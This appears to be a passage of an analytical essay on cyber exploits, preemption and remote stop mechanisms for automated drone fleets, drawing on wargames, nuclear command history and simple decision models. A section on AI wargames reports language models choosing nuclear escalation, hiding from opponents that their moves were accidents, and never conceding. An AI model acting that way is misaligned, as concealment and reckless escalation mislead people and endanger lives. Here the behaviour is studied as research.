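If B's access is certain to last, B never gains by hurrying to strike. If the access has an even chance of lasting, B should strike once it thinks war is more than about 28 percent likely. If the access is certain to close, the threshold is only 16 percent. B feels this pressure even though A cannot disable B's forces, because B fears having to fight without its advantage.

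The pressure on A to strike first depends on what A believes about B, whether or not the belief is true. If A thinks B could disable A's force nine times in ten, it has reason to strike first when the chance of attack is above the 0.625 worked out earlier. According to CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, leaders who think an intruder has taken away their ability to retaliate may be tempted to use their nuclear weapons first.

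Lindsay is less sure that they would. He lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, and he thinks only the cyber commitment problem does so through a straightforward calculation of costs and benefits. Under some further assumptions, it might be rational for the attacker to strike before it loses its access. He thinks it is not strictly rational for the victim to rush to launch, because a state that discovers its position is getting worse should be keener to negotiate. He also considers all of these routes to nuclear war very unlikely. His argument for restraint is weaker in the island example, because A has less to fear from retaliation than a nuclear state does, but A would still be better off conceding than losing its fleet and then the island.

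A step that reduces one side's pressure to strike first can increase the other's. If A starts replacing its codes, it will soon have less to fear from a forged order. But if B sees the first new codes go out, B may have only hours left to use the old ones.

### What AI does to the life of an exploit

AI could increase or reduce this pressure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reasons that if AI helps defenders find and patch flaws faster, attackers will feel more pressure to act before they lose their access. More frequent routine updates would have the same effect, since they can remove flaws that defenders had not noticed. But if AI lets attackers find new flaws on demand, they have less reason to hurry and less need to plant code during a crisis, a step that could provoke the other side. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary.

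Under the earlier formula, if B's access has a 30 percent chance of surviving and B could not replace it, B should strike once war is more than 21 percent likely. If B instead has an 80 percent chance of finding a new way in when the old one closes, its overall chance of having access is 86 percent, and the threshold for striking rises to 58 percent.

Evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that the discovery of flaws has sped up. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports through most of 2025 put the number of flaws found by AI in single or double digits, but one Anthropic model released in February 2026 found more than 500. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws were publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, though this count includes flaws that people found without AI. AI-discovered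 flaws are also more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to a Google analysis described in *Google* (Kovacs, 2026).

All this has made old estimates of persistence unreliable. Axelrod and Iliev cited a study in which other researchers independently found only 3 to 5 percent of several hundred browser flaws over three years. An exploit built on one of those flaws would therefore have had a persistence close to 1. They predicted that more effort to find flaws would lower persistence and lead holders to use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes.

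Repairs have not kept pace with discovery. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search for flaws in thousands of open-source projects. According to company figures quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or about 6 percent. Timing explains part of the gap, because the industry normally allows 90 days before making a flaw public, according to Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier nevertheless found the low number of patches odd and criticized the company for withholding details. Aspen Digital reviewed the months after Mythos appeared and also concluded that faster discovery had not led to faster repairs.

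Lohn had expected installation to be the slow step, because an update can cause outages or interfere with other systems. Hendrix and Faler report that outages in November at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and several other organizations suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked, so the pace may be easing.

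Slow installation of a repair keeps an exploit usable after the flaw is found, but it can also give the attacker a deadline. Suppose a supplier announces a repair for the radio software in A's drones, and A needs three weeks to install it across the fleet. B now knows roughly when it will lose access to the drones. If a crisis occurs within those three weeks, B is under more pressure to strike first than if it had never heard of the repair.

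Most of this evidence concerns commercial and open-source software. A's halt channel may include some of it, but only A can set a thousand AI agents to search the rest for vulnerabilities, because B cannot download it. For the secret parts of the channel, AI may therefore shorten the life of B's access without making it much easier to replace. This would put B under more pressure to strike before it loses access than if replacement also became easier.

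AI might also weaken the cyber commitment problem. Lohn suggests that defenders could test their systems with tools like those their rivals have, to better judge how vulnerable they are. He also considers a future in which attackers could get in even after announcing their targets. B could then threaten A openly, and A would have reason to believe the threat. But A would also know that repairing one flaw did not make it safe, so B would have less need to hurry, while A would become more afraid of waiting.

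### Reasons to keep the access unused

B can test its exploit only on a copy of A's channel, if it can build one, so it may doubt that the exploit works at all. This doubt considerably reduces the pressure to strike before the access closes. If B puts the exploit's chance of working at 50 percent rather than 90 percent, it should not strike unless war is more than 53 percent likely, even if the access is certain to close. B would be less restrained if it overestimated the exploit's chance of working.

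Lindsay thinks an attacker would want other forces in reserve in case the operation failed. If B needs missiles and ships ready before it sends the forged order, it can't act the moment it learns that A is changing its codes, so it will miss some chances to send it.

The access may also be worth more to B as a source of intelligence. Through the halt channel, B might be able to see which drones are fueled, where they are and whether A has ordered an attack. In a crisis, that information could show B that A was not about to strike, which would remove B's reason for striking first. Lindsay counts the wish to preserve access as a source of restraint in cyber operations generally, separate from the fear of retaliation. But A cannot tell espionage from preparation for an attack, so if it discovers B in the channel, it may conclude that an attack is coming even if B was only checking whether A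 planned to strike.

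## What crisis wargames and past conflicts show

The models described so far assume that governments weigh the risk of being disabled and act on the result. Real leaders may be more frightened or more careful than that. No state is known to have disarmed another with a cyberattack, so researchers have had to rely on wargames and on how other wars began.

### A wargame with 580 players

The experiment closest to the island crisis concerns nuclear forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams between May 2018 and May 2020. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with players in roles such as head of state and minister of defense. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 15 percent called themselves cyber experts, and a similar share called themselves nuclear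 experts.

Our State faces Other State, a nuclear-armed neighbor of equal strength. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Twenty of the groups played only the first scenario.

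The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or, in the control group, neither. Teams with an exploit learned that they could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, with a "high probability of success" but for an unknown length of time. Teams with a vulnerability read an intelligence report that Other State had the same kind of access to their NC3. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and marked its actions on a list of sixteen, and the players then filled in surveys about their reasons.

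The teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons. If fear of being disabled leads to preemption, they should have been the quickest to use them, because they had the most to lose by waiting.

| | Exploit and vulnerability | Exploit only | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in first / second scenario | 30 / 26 | 27 / 24 | 30 / 23 | 28 / 24 |
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
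| Nuclear attack, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyberattack on NC3, second scenario | 92% | 82% | just over 30% (pooled with "neither") | just over 30% (pooled with "vulnerability only") |
| Nuclear attack, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

In the second scenario, 81 percent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The share was almost 90 percent among teams with an exploit and lowest among teams with only a vulnerability.

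The article gives these percentages without significance tests, but the counts are easy to reconstruct. About eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, and none of the 47 without one did. If the exploit made no difference, chance would produce a split that lopsided about six times in a thousand, by Fisher's exact test. About five exploit-only teams and about three teams with both conditions used nuclear weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in alerts in the first scenario could be too, since a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

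Schneider and colleagues also looked for counterforce in the written plans and found it in 43 plans for the second scenario. Twenty of those teams relied only on a cyberattack against NC3, and another 19 combined one with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. The other four planned physical attacks without the cyberattack, and none of them had received the exploit. The article does not break these counts down by condition, though it reports that exploit-only teams were more inclined to add air or naval strikes.

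*Hacking Nuclear Stability* does not report how often teams chose predelegation or automation. Neither was among the sixteen actions on the form it reproduces, so it is telling that "many" teams with a vulnerability thought of them and wrote them in. One team proposed "dead hand" orders, under which the arsenal would retaliate even if its leaders could no longer command it. Another wanted to disconnect its NC3 and leave it to run autonomously.

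### Confidence mattered more than fear

In the vulnerability-only teams, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. These players behaved much as Lindsay expects a state to behave when it discovers its own weakness. No team cited fear about its vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

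This weakens the premise that each side fears waiting because it knows it could be disabled, or at least the inference that this fear leads to an attack. The premise that states respond by giving up control is better supported. So is the premise of a large advantage, though only in the sense that players believed in it. The game cannot test whether automated forces can be stopped remotely, or whether an opponent could trigger the stop, because its designers built the equivalent into the scenario.

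But counting only nuclear use misses other kinds of preemption. The exploit is the counterpart of the forged stop order in the island crisis, and teams used it readily. Almost half of the exploit-only teams attacked Other State's NC3 in the first scenario, before the full invasion. Teams that also had a vulnerability did so about half as often, so exposure to the same attack seems to have restrained some of them. That restraint had disappeared by the second scenario, when 92 percent of them attacked. Fear led one of these teams to disable its opponent by non-nuclear means. It reasoned that it "must assume our NC3 system is compromised" and should therefore hit Other State's system to buy time.

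Schneider and colleagues attribute the use of the exploit largely to overconfidence. This is hard to establish from the teams that had the exploit, because the researchers had told them it would probably work, and using it was a reasonable response to an invasion. Better evidence comes from the teams that had no exploit. Just over 30 percent of them wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway, often as the centerpiece, although nothing in their briefing suggested that they had one. Some vulnerable teams apparently also underestimated the enemy's cyberattack, since they planned to patch a flaw that the researchers had told them they could not locate or fix.

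They also tended to see the exploit as a mild option, and many chose it because it was covert and seemed less escalatory than air strikes. Yet one team with a vulnerability in its NC3 ordered its local commanders to respond to a successful attack on that system with nuclear weapons. If governments are similarly divided, B could send a forged stop order believing it was avoiding bloodshed, while A could treat the order as the first attack of a war.

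That team also planned to tell Other State about its order, hoping to deter the cyberattack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) offers some support for this idea. Automation can make a nuclear threat more believable because a leader may hesitate to carry out a ruinous threat, while a computer will carry it out unless it has been instructed to weigh the cost. A could try something similar by announcing that part of its fleet would not obey an order to stop.

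### What the game leaves out

The researchers deliberately made the exploit and the vulnerability more powerful than real ones are likely to be, reasoning that if even an extreme cyber threat had little effect on a crisis, a weaker one would have less. This makes it more convincing that vulnerable teams did not resort to nuclear preemption, but the boldness of the teams with the exploit is less convincing because a real government would have to estimate whether its access worked and might well hesitate.

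A more serious gap for crisis stability is that nobody played the opponent, Other State, and each team made one move per scenario. The spiral that Schelling studied, in which one side's precautions alarm the other, therefore could not begin. The game tests whether fear would lead a government to strike without such a spiral, but not whether two governments could frighten each other into striking.

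The nuclear setting also matters a great deal, because players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons but not conventional force. They described nuclear use as a Rubicon, and one team impeached its own head of state for urging it. In the second scenario, 85 percent of all teams ordered air attacks and 78 percent ordered attacks at sea, although these were not first strikes, because Other State had already invaded. If the nuclear taboo held the vulnerable teams back, their restraint gives little reason to expect the same of A and B, who would be deciding whether to fire conventional missiles at uncrewed boats.

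Finally, the players did not risk losing a real city or election. Defenders of wargames usually say that three hours of arguing with colleagues is closer to a real decision than filling in a survey alone, and the format does seem to affect the answer. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used both a survey and an experimental wargame called SIGNAL to test whether tailored nuclear weapons make escalation more likely. They appeared to in the survey, but the trend diminished in the wargame. It would be unwise to treat the 21 percent in the table as a forecast of what cabinets would do.

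### Wargames about AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on randomized crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security institutions. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This suggests that automation alone does not make people rush to attack, but the finding does not cover cases where they know how to switch the automation off.

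More recent games have used AI models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 nuclear crises. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In one scenario, called First Strike Fear, the models received a warning of an imminent enemy attack, and the game lasted at most 15 turns.

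The models handled this warning very differently. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game, reasoning that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Claude noticed that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, started with no escalation at all and eventually won its game against Gemini. GPT-5.2 backed away from preemption in early rounds that had no enforced deadline, even when told that survival required it. With a deadline, it escalated to the last step short of all-out nuclear war, and a simulated accident then turned that move into all-out nuclear war.

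Across all the scenarios, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario's other features. The pattern is still worrying for the island crisis, because B also faces a deadline if it is about to lose its access.

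In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced at least one model's move with a more aggressive one and told only that model that this was an accident. No model ever told its opponent that the move was unintended, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Software that interpreted a batch of silent drones the same way would mistake a fault for an attack. The models also never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing badly. In the worked example, giving A the option to concede removed most of the danger, so an adviser that never recommended conceding would bring much of it back.

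The games provide no real evidence that attacking first is an advantage. The side with the role of aggressor did not move first. It won 10 of the 18 games between different models, or 56 percent, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 18 flips about 41 percent of the time.

It is also unclear how much of this behavior comes from the models themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a small game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and the AI players kept taking the available ways out of the dispute. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not change this, but instructing it to settle the dispute on its own terms did, and nuclear attacks followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their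 own moves while Payne's chose from a menu, so they do not know which difference between the two studies mattered. If the objective is responsible, the wording of an order such as "recover the island" could matter more than which model receives it.

League and Dawson also complain that most wargames billed as scientific have too few runs, too few controls and no measure of statistical significance. The 580-player game does better than most on runs and controls. However, none of these games gave players an automated conventional force that an opponent could halt, which is the experiment most needed to test the argument. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames with human players on AI in nuclear crises. A conventional version would also be useful, preferably with a second team playing the opponent.

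### Wars that began from fear of an attack

*Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, found very few preemptive wars, which suggests that fear of going second is not a common cause of war. According to Richard Betts's *Striking First* (2003), Reiter counted three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter identified preemptive wars by their motive, writing that preemption "is motivated by fear, not by greed" (quoted in E-International Relations).

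The Six-Day War is the closest of the three to the island crisis. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Israel went on to win the war. Betts thinks this is the one clear case in which preemption was right. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel's borders were hard to defend. Waiting hurt Israel even if no attack came, because it could not keep its reservists mobilized for long without wrecking its economy.

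Some scholars doubt that Israel attacked out of fear. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, sets out three conditions that a preemptive war must meet and disputes that the 1967 war was preemptive. The historian Roland Popp argues that Israel's leaders saw the closure of the strait as an opportunity to change the status quo. An attacker who wins as easily as Israel did will always face suspicion of opportunism, because a weak opponent is less of a threat and a more attractive target.

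In the two other cases, fear misled governments. China fought in Korea because it expected American forces to attack it once they reached the Yalu River, an expectation Betts considers almost certainly wrong. In 1914 the European powers had built their war plans around rapid mobilization and attack, so once one of them mobilized, the others felt they had to follow.

According to Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, between 19 and 33 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. This is far more than Reiter's three, largely because Lindley also counts preventive wars, and many more governments have fought to forestall a distant threat than an imminent one. For A and B, this is a reason to worry about the years before the crisis as well as the crisis itself. If A learned that B was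 within a year of breaking into its halt channel and attacked to prevent that, the attack would appear in Lindley's count but not in Reiter's.

Betts argues that preemption is rare because a government can seldom tell whether an opponent is preparing to attack or only taking precautions out of fear, and because starting a war would bring certain harm to avert an attack that might never come. The same reasoning would restrain A, provided people had time to think it through.

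Critics of the rarity argument reply that a list of wars leaves out the near misses. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Strategic Air Command was on hair-trigger alert, and Betts counts the crisis among those that could have ended like 1914 or worse. Reiter's total excludes it because neither side attacked. Payne makes a similar point about the nuclear taboo, which may look strong because the only crises available to study ended without nuclear use. The objection is fair, since near misses show that the danger was real, but leaders in those crises also found a reason to wait. Anyone claiming that preemption nearly happened often has to find the evidence case by case.

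The more important doubt concerns how much an attacker could gain in the past by striking first. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* holds that preemptive wars are rare because the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the losses from fighting. If that is the reason, the historical rate comes from a time when hardly any state could disable most of an opponent's force in one morning. Israel could in 1967, and its attack is one of the three cases. A single example cannot prove this explanation, but it suggests that the historical rate would be a poor guide if a halt channel had a known flaw.

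Reiter's count is also a poor guide to how often wars open with a disabling strike. His list does not include Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor or Russia's attack on the KA-SAT network, both of which were attempts to cripple an opponent at the outset. In both cases the attacker had its own reasons for war and used the opening strike to improve its chances. The record is therefore better evidence that disabling an opponent early is attractive than that fear of being disabled starts wars.

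### Why cyber operations have seldom led to violence

States have been breaking into each other's networks for decades, and the victims have rarely responded with force. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews four kinds of research on these operations: large datasets of cyber incidents, studies of cyber operations during conventional wars, wargames, and survey experiments. All four suggest that crises involving cyber operations are no more violent than other crises. In some cases, the operations may even have eased tensions by giving governments an alternative to force.

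Whether this would hold for an attack that disarms its victim depends on why it has held so far. Lindsay and Gartzke favor the explanation that the physical effects of most cyberattacks are small or short-lived. If they are right, the finding would not carry over to an attack that halts a thousand drones while missiles are on their way, because its effects would be large and, for practical purposes, lasting.

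Another explanation is emotional: Sarah Kreps and Schneider conclude that cyberattacks may not provoke people the way more visible uses of force do. This might apply to a forged stop order, which kills nobody by itself. If B did nothing further, A's government could perhaps repair the channel and treat the incident as an outrage to be settled by negotiation. Once B's missiles landed, the public would react to them rather than to the order.

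Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that exploits are too hard to create and maintain to be good tools for coercion, but B would be using its access to win, not to coerce A. Lindsay and Joseph Nye argue that because civilian and military networks have many links, an attacker has reason to fear damaging systems it also depends on. Attacking a dedicated military channel would involve little of that risk.

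Datasets of cyber incidents also suffer from selection bias. States choose their peacetime targets partly because they expect the victim to tolerate the attack, and they have good reason to save their most damaging access for a war. The datasets therefore contain many thefts of information and brief disruptions but almost nothing that resembles disarmament, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a disabling strike.

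The victims in these datasets also had time to decide how to respond. A power company that loses its network can restore the supply first, and its government can spend months working out who was responsible. But A would have only the ten minutes before B's first missiles arrived to decide what to do with the weapons it could still control, or would have to decide before it knew whether there were any missiles.

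The research does help with discoveries made in quiet periods. If A found B's code in its halt channel two years before the crisis, the record suggests that A would remove the code, perhaps complain in public, and quite possibly plant something in B's network in return. A would be very unlikely to start a war over it. There are few comparable cases for a discovery made while both fleets are deployed around the island.

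## Why states leave stop mechanisms out

A government that found an intruder's code in its halt channel could remove the code or get rid of the channel altogether. The clearest precedent for going without such a channel dates from the early Cold War. American missiles on test flights usually carried command destruct, a system that let their operators destroy them by radio signal if they flew off course. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put it on missiles meant for war. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's explanation that SAC feared the Soviets "might find a way to detonate them all in midflight".

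General Thomas Power, who led SAC, warned that such a mechanism "would create a fail-disable potential", meaning that enemy agents who understood it could turn the weapon into a dud. Allen and Levin read this as an objection to recalling or destroying missiles after launch. It also applies to a coded lock on launch, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows the Pentagon postponing a decision on such a lock for its main land-based missile. In both cases, people feared a common-mode failure, which is also the danger A faces with a single stop order for a thousand drones.

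The United States later accepted an obligation that fits awkwardly with SAC's refusal. Under Article 2 of the Accidents Agreement, which it signed with the Soviet Union on 30 September 1971, a state whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident or an unauthorized launch must immediately make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". The physicist Sherman Frankel reports in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that the United States had deployed no means of diverting or destroying a nuclear-armed missile in flight. He searched the archives of the Air Force and several contractors and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea. Frankel had a reason to stress this gap, since he wanted the United States to build a coded destruct system, but Allen and Levin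 report that the gap still existed in 2024.

Washington probably did not break the agreement. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, described the obligation as one to make "every feasible effort", and a state with no way to reach its missile can do very little. The agreement required effort after an accident but did not require anyone to build the equipment for reaching a missile beforehand.

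SAC did accept some kinds of stop order. Bomber crews could be told to turn back partway to their targets. Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, adds that American nuclear forces kept codes for a war-termination order in the same safes as their launch codes. That order would have set a time for launches to cease. Missile crews could also veto a launch. If one two-person crew voted to launch, its squadron of fifty missiles would fire after a delay of at least 30 minutes, unless another surviving crew objected. Under all these arrangements, people could question a suspicious order, whereas a missile in flight has nobody aboard to do so. A's drones fall between bombers and missiles, since they may stay in the air for hours like a bomber but have no crew to question an order.

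### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that serve one aim work against the other. An extra lock, for example, makes an unauthorized launch less likely but adds a part that could fail during an authorized one. A stop mechanism helps prevent unwanted use while its owner controls it, but a forged stop order would block an attack that leaders had ordered.

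Military organizations have tended to care more that weapons always fire when ordered than that they never fire without authorization. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes an incident on 23 October 2010, when a launch control center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for nearly an hour because a technician had installed a circuit card improperly. Much of the discussion afterward was about whether the United States could still have fired them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, thought it more important that the launch centers had lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorized launch.

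Even an installed safeguard can be useless if the people operating it dislike it. According to Blair (2015), Minuteman crews had to set a panel to an eight-digit code before they could fire, but until 1977 the code was 00000000. Their checklist included making sure that the panel showed all zeros. Robert McNamara, who had considered the locks essential as secretary of defense in the 1960s, learned this from Blair decades later. He replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" (quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*).

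The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's documents make this hard to believe. A 1973 manual gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting, and SAC's own history for 1977 describes a program to remove the enabling code from the launch centers, so that crews would have to receive it with their orders. SAC wanted the change partly to save money. It hoped to manage with fewer crews and let one crew member sleep during a shift, so it needed a substitute for the rule that two people watch each other.

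### Interference, silence and habit

One reason to leave out a safeguard is the fear that an enemy will trigger it. Commanders also fear losing contact with their superiors, and some dislike outside control. People often confuse these reasons, but not all of them apply to a stop mechanism.

Concerns about reliability and command authority contributed a good deal to the US Navy's long resistance to permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Frankel writes that as of 1990, some 30 years after the United States began locking weapons overseas, the Navy still had no PALs on the thousands of nuclear weapons aboard its vessels and relied on human procedures instead. The retired submarine commanders he consulted were "implacably opposed" to PALs and very uncomfortable with destroying missiles after launch, mainly because both would make the weapons more complex and less reliable.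 If they had to choose, they leaned toward destruction after launch. Frankel points out that reversing a commander's action is different from preventing him from firing, which suggests that the commanders wanted to protect their authority as well as the reliability of their weapons.

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook on security engineering, explains why Britain's submarines rely on procedure. Under the American approach, a submarine commander might be unable to arm his weapons if an attack had destroyed the United States and killed the president and his successors, and this worried the British government. British officers therefore keep the arming material in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire without hearing from anyone.

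This is a good argument against a lock that needs a code from shore, since the weapon stays unusable if the code fails to arrive. It hardly applies to a stop order, because a weapon that doesn't receive one keeps working. Lost communications would count against a stop mechanism only if it halted the weapon whenever contact ended, in which case B could stop A's drones by jamming them. British practice is therefore a weaker precedent than SAC's refusal of command destruct, even though both left a weapon that nobody could control from a distance.

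The superpowers also took other steps because they feared an attack could silence their leaders. President Eisenhower gave senior commanders advance instructions for using nuclear weapons if an attack had killed him or he was missing, although he was "very fearful of having written papers on this matter", according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof) Cites National Security* (2013). Blair reports that Soviet leaders found such predelegation abhorrent because their political system depended on central control. They instead built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), once the system was switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch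 authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Some vulnerable teams in the 580-player wargame turned to similar measures.

Trust in the people holding the weapons also mattered. The first PALs went on American weapons in allied countries, and President Kennedy ordered technical controls for the roughly 7,000 weapons then with NATO commands. Officials justified the controls to Congress as protection against foreigners, although Kennedy's science adviser worried most about a rogue officer. The military tolerated locks on weapons that allies might seize, but resisted them for much longer on weapons it held itself. If A lent drones to an ally, A's generals might well insist on a stop order that they did not want for the drones they kept.

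States also put fewer checks on a force that is easy to destroy. In the 1990s a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over a radio transmitter that the Navy used to send launch orders to its missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected launch order. According to Blair, the Air Force did not make this change for its Minuteman crews, because they might lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack. A submarine can hide while its officers check an order, unlike a missile in a silo or a drone parked on an airfield that B has already targeted.

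### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed the makers of much cheaper weapons toward similar choices. At first, pilots steered most of the small attack drones there into their targets by radio while watching a video feed. If the enemy jams the radio link, such a drone usually crashes or misses. In 2024, Russian units began using drones that trail a thin optical fiber, and Ukraine followed. The fiber carries the pilot's signals, so radio jamming does not affect them. Both sides have also fitted some drones with software that, if the radio link fails, keeps steering toward the target the pilot picked, typically over the last few hundred meters.

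The fiber lets the pilot call off the attack up to the last moment by turning the drone aside, and the enemy can interfere only by damaging the fiber or reaching the pilot's equipment. But the spool limits the drone's range, the fiber can snag or break, and every drone needs its own pilot, so A could not run a thousand drones around an island this way.

The homing software does remove a kind of stop. The enemy can stop an ordinary radio-controlled drone by jamming it, although nobody designed the drone to be stopped that way. Homing software keeps the drone going after the link is lost, so jamming no longer stops it, and the pilot cannot break off if he realizes in the last seconds that he has picked the wrong vehicle. Still, a person chose the target, and the loss of control is brief. Most of the change comes from the enemy breaking the link and the designer deciding what the drone should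 do next. A drone that searched for its own targets for an hour and had no receiver would remove the stop more fully. Developers on both sides have worked on drones that find targets themselves, but people have chosen the targets for most of the war.

Some weapons have also gained links that they originally lacked. Russia's long-range Geran drones, which are based on an Iranian design, at first flew to coordinates their crews entered before launch, and no one could recall them. Russia later added cameras and radio modems to some of them so that operators could steer them in flight. It presumably did this to hit more targets, but operators could also use the link to call off an attack.

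The war in Ukraine supports the prediction that militaries will give up some control when an enemy exploits the systems that provide it. It is weaker evidence that they would remove a stop order for fear of a forged one. Both armies faced jamming daily, and the harm from ignoring it was obvious within weeks. A would be deciding before a war had started, and may never have seen the threat to its halt channel.

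### When removal pays

Suppose A has a 2 percent chance each year of needing to halt its force, perhaps because of a software fault. If the stop mechanism works 80 percent of the time and spares A 50 units of harm when it does, its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.8 × 50, or 0.8 units a year.

Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance of war each year, and that A would lose 500 if B triggered the halt at the outset. If x is the chance that B could trigger it, A's expected loss from the mechanism is 0.01 × x × 500, or 5x, a year. A does better without the mechanism if 5x exceeds 0.8, or x is above 16 percent.

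The threshold moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | B's chance above which removal pays |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Chance of needing a halt falls to 1%, the same as the chance of war | 8% |
| Both chances rise tenfold in a crisis | 16% |
| Only the chance of war rises tenfold | 1.6% |
| A would lose 50,000 if B triggered the halt | 0.16% |

The second row reflects Frankel's suspicion that during the Cold War an unauthorized launch may have been about as likely as an authorized one. When the two probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and only the mechanism's reliability and the sizes of the two harms matter. In the crisis rows, war is more likely, which counts against the mechanism, but an accident is also more likely because both fleets are deployed, which counts in its favor. A government that considers only the higher risk of war will disable its stop mechanism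 when it is most likely to need it.

The last row helps to explain SAC's attitude. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." That standard is much too strict for A's drones, where the mechanism is worth keeping at a risk of 10 or even 15 percent. It is closer to reasonable for a nuclear deterrent, whose failure could lead to a country's destruction. But the harm from a runaway nuclear missile would also be far larger than 50, so the threshold for nuclear forces need not be as low as 0.16 percent.

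A can estimate most of these numbers from trials and exercises, but it has much less evidence about x because B hides its access. If A's intelligence service can only place x between 5 and 40 percent, the calculation will not settle the matter, and the decision will probably follow the habits of the service.

### When both sides remove it

A has counted only the harm to itself. If A's drones keep attacking after a fault, most of their victims may be B's sailors or the crews of passing merchant ships. Suppose a successful halt also spares B a harm of 150. The mechanism is then worth 3.2 a year to the two states together, and the threshold rises to 64 percent. If B's chance of triggering the halt lies between 16 and 64 percent, A will remove a mechanism that would be worth keeping if A gave B's losses the same weight as its own. (The true joint threshold is higher, because part of what A loses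 in a war is a gain for B.) Frankel likewise wrote that each side would benefit if the other installed a destruct system on its nuclear missiles.

Now let both governments face the same choice, with x at 30 percent. By removing its mechanism, A avoids an expected loss of 1.5 and gives up a benefit of 0.8, so it gains 0.7 a year. It also exposes B to an expected harm of 0.02 × 0.8 × 150, or 2.4. A's yearly results, compared with both sides keeping their mechanisms, are:

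| | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 0 | −2.4 |
| A removes | 0.7 | −1.7 |

A is 0.7 better off without the mechanism, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both leave it out and end up 1.7 worse off than if both had included it. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither government is reckless or mistaken.

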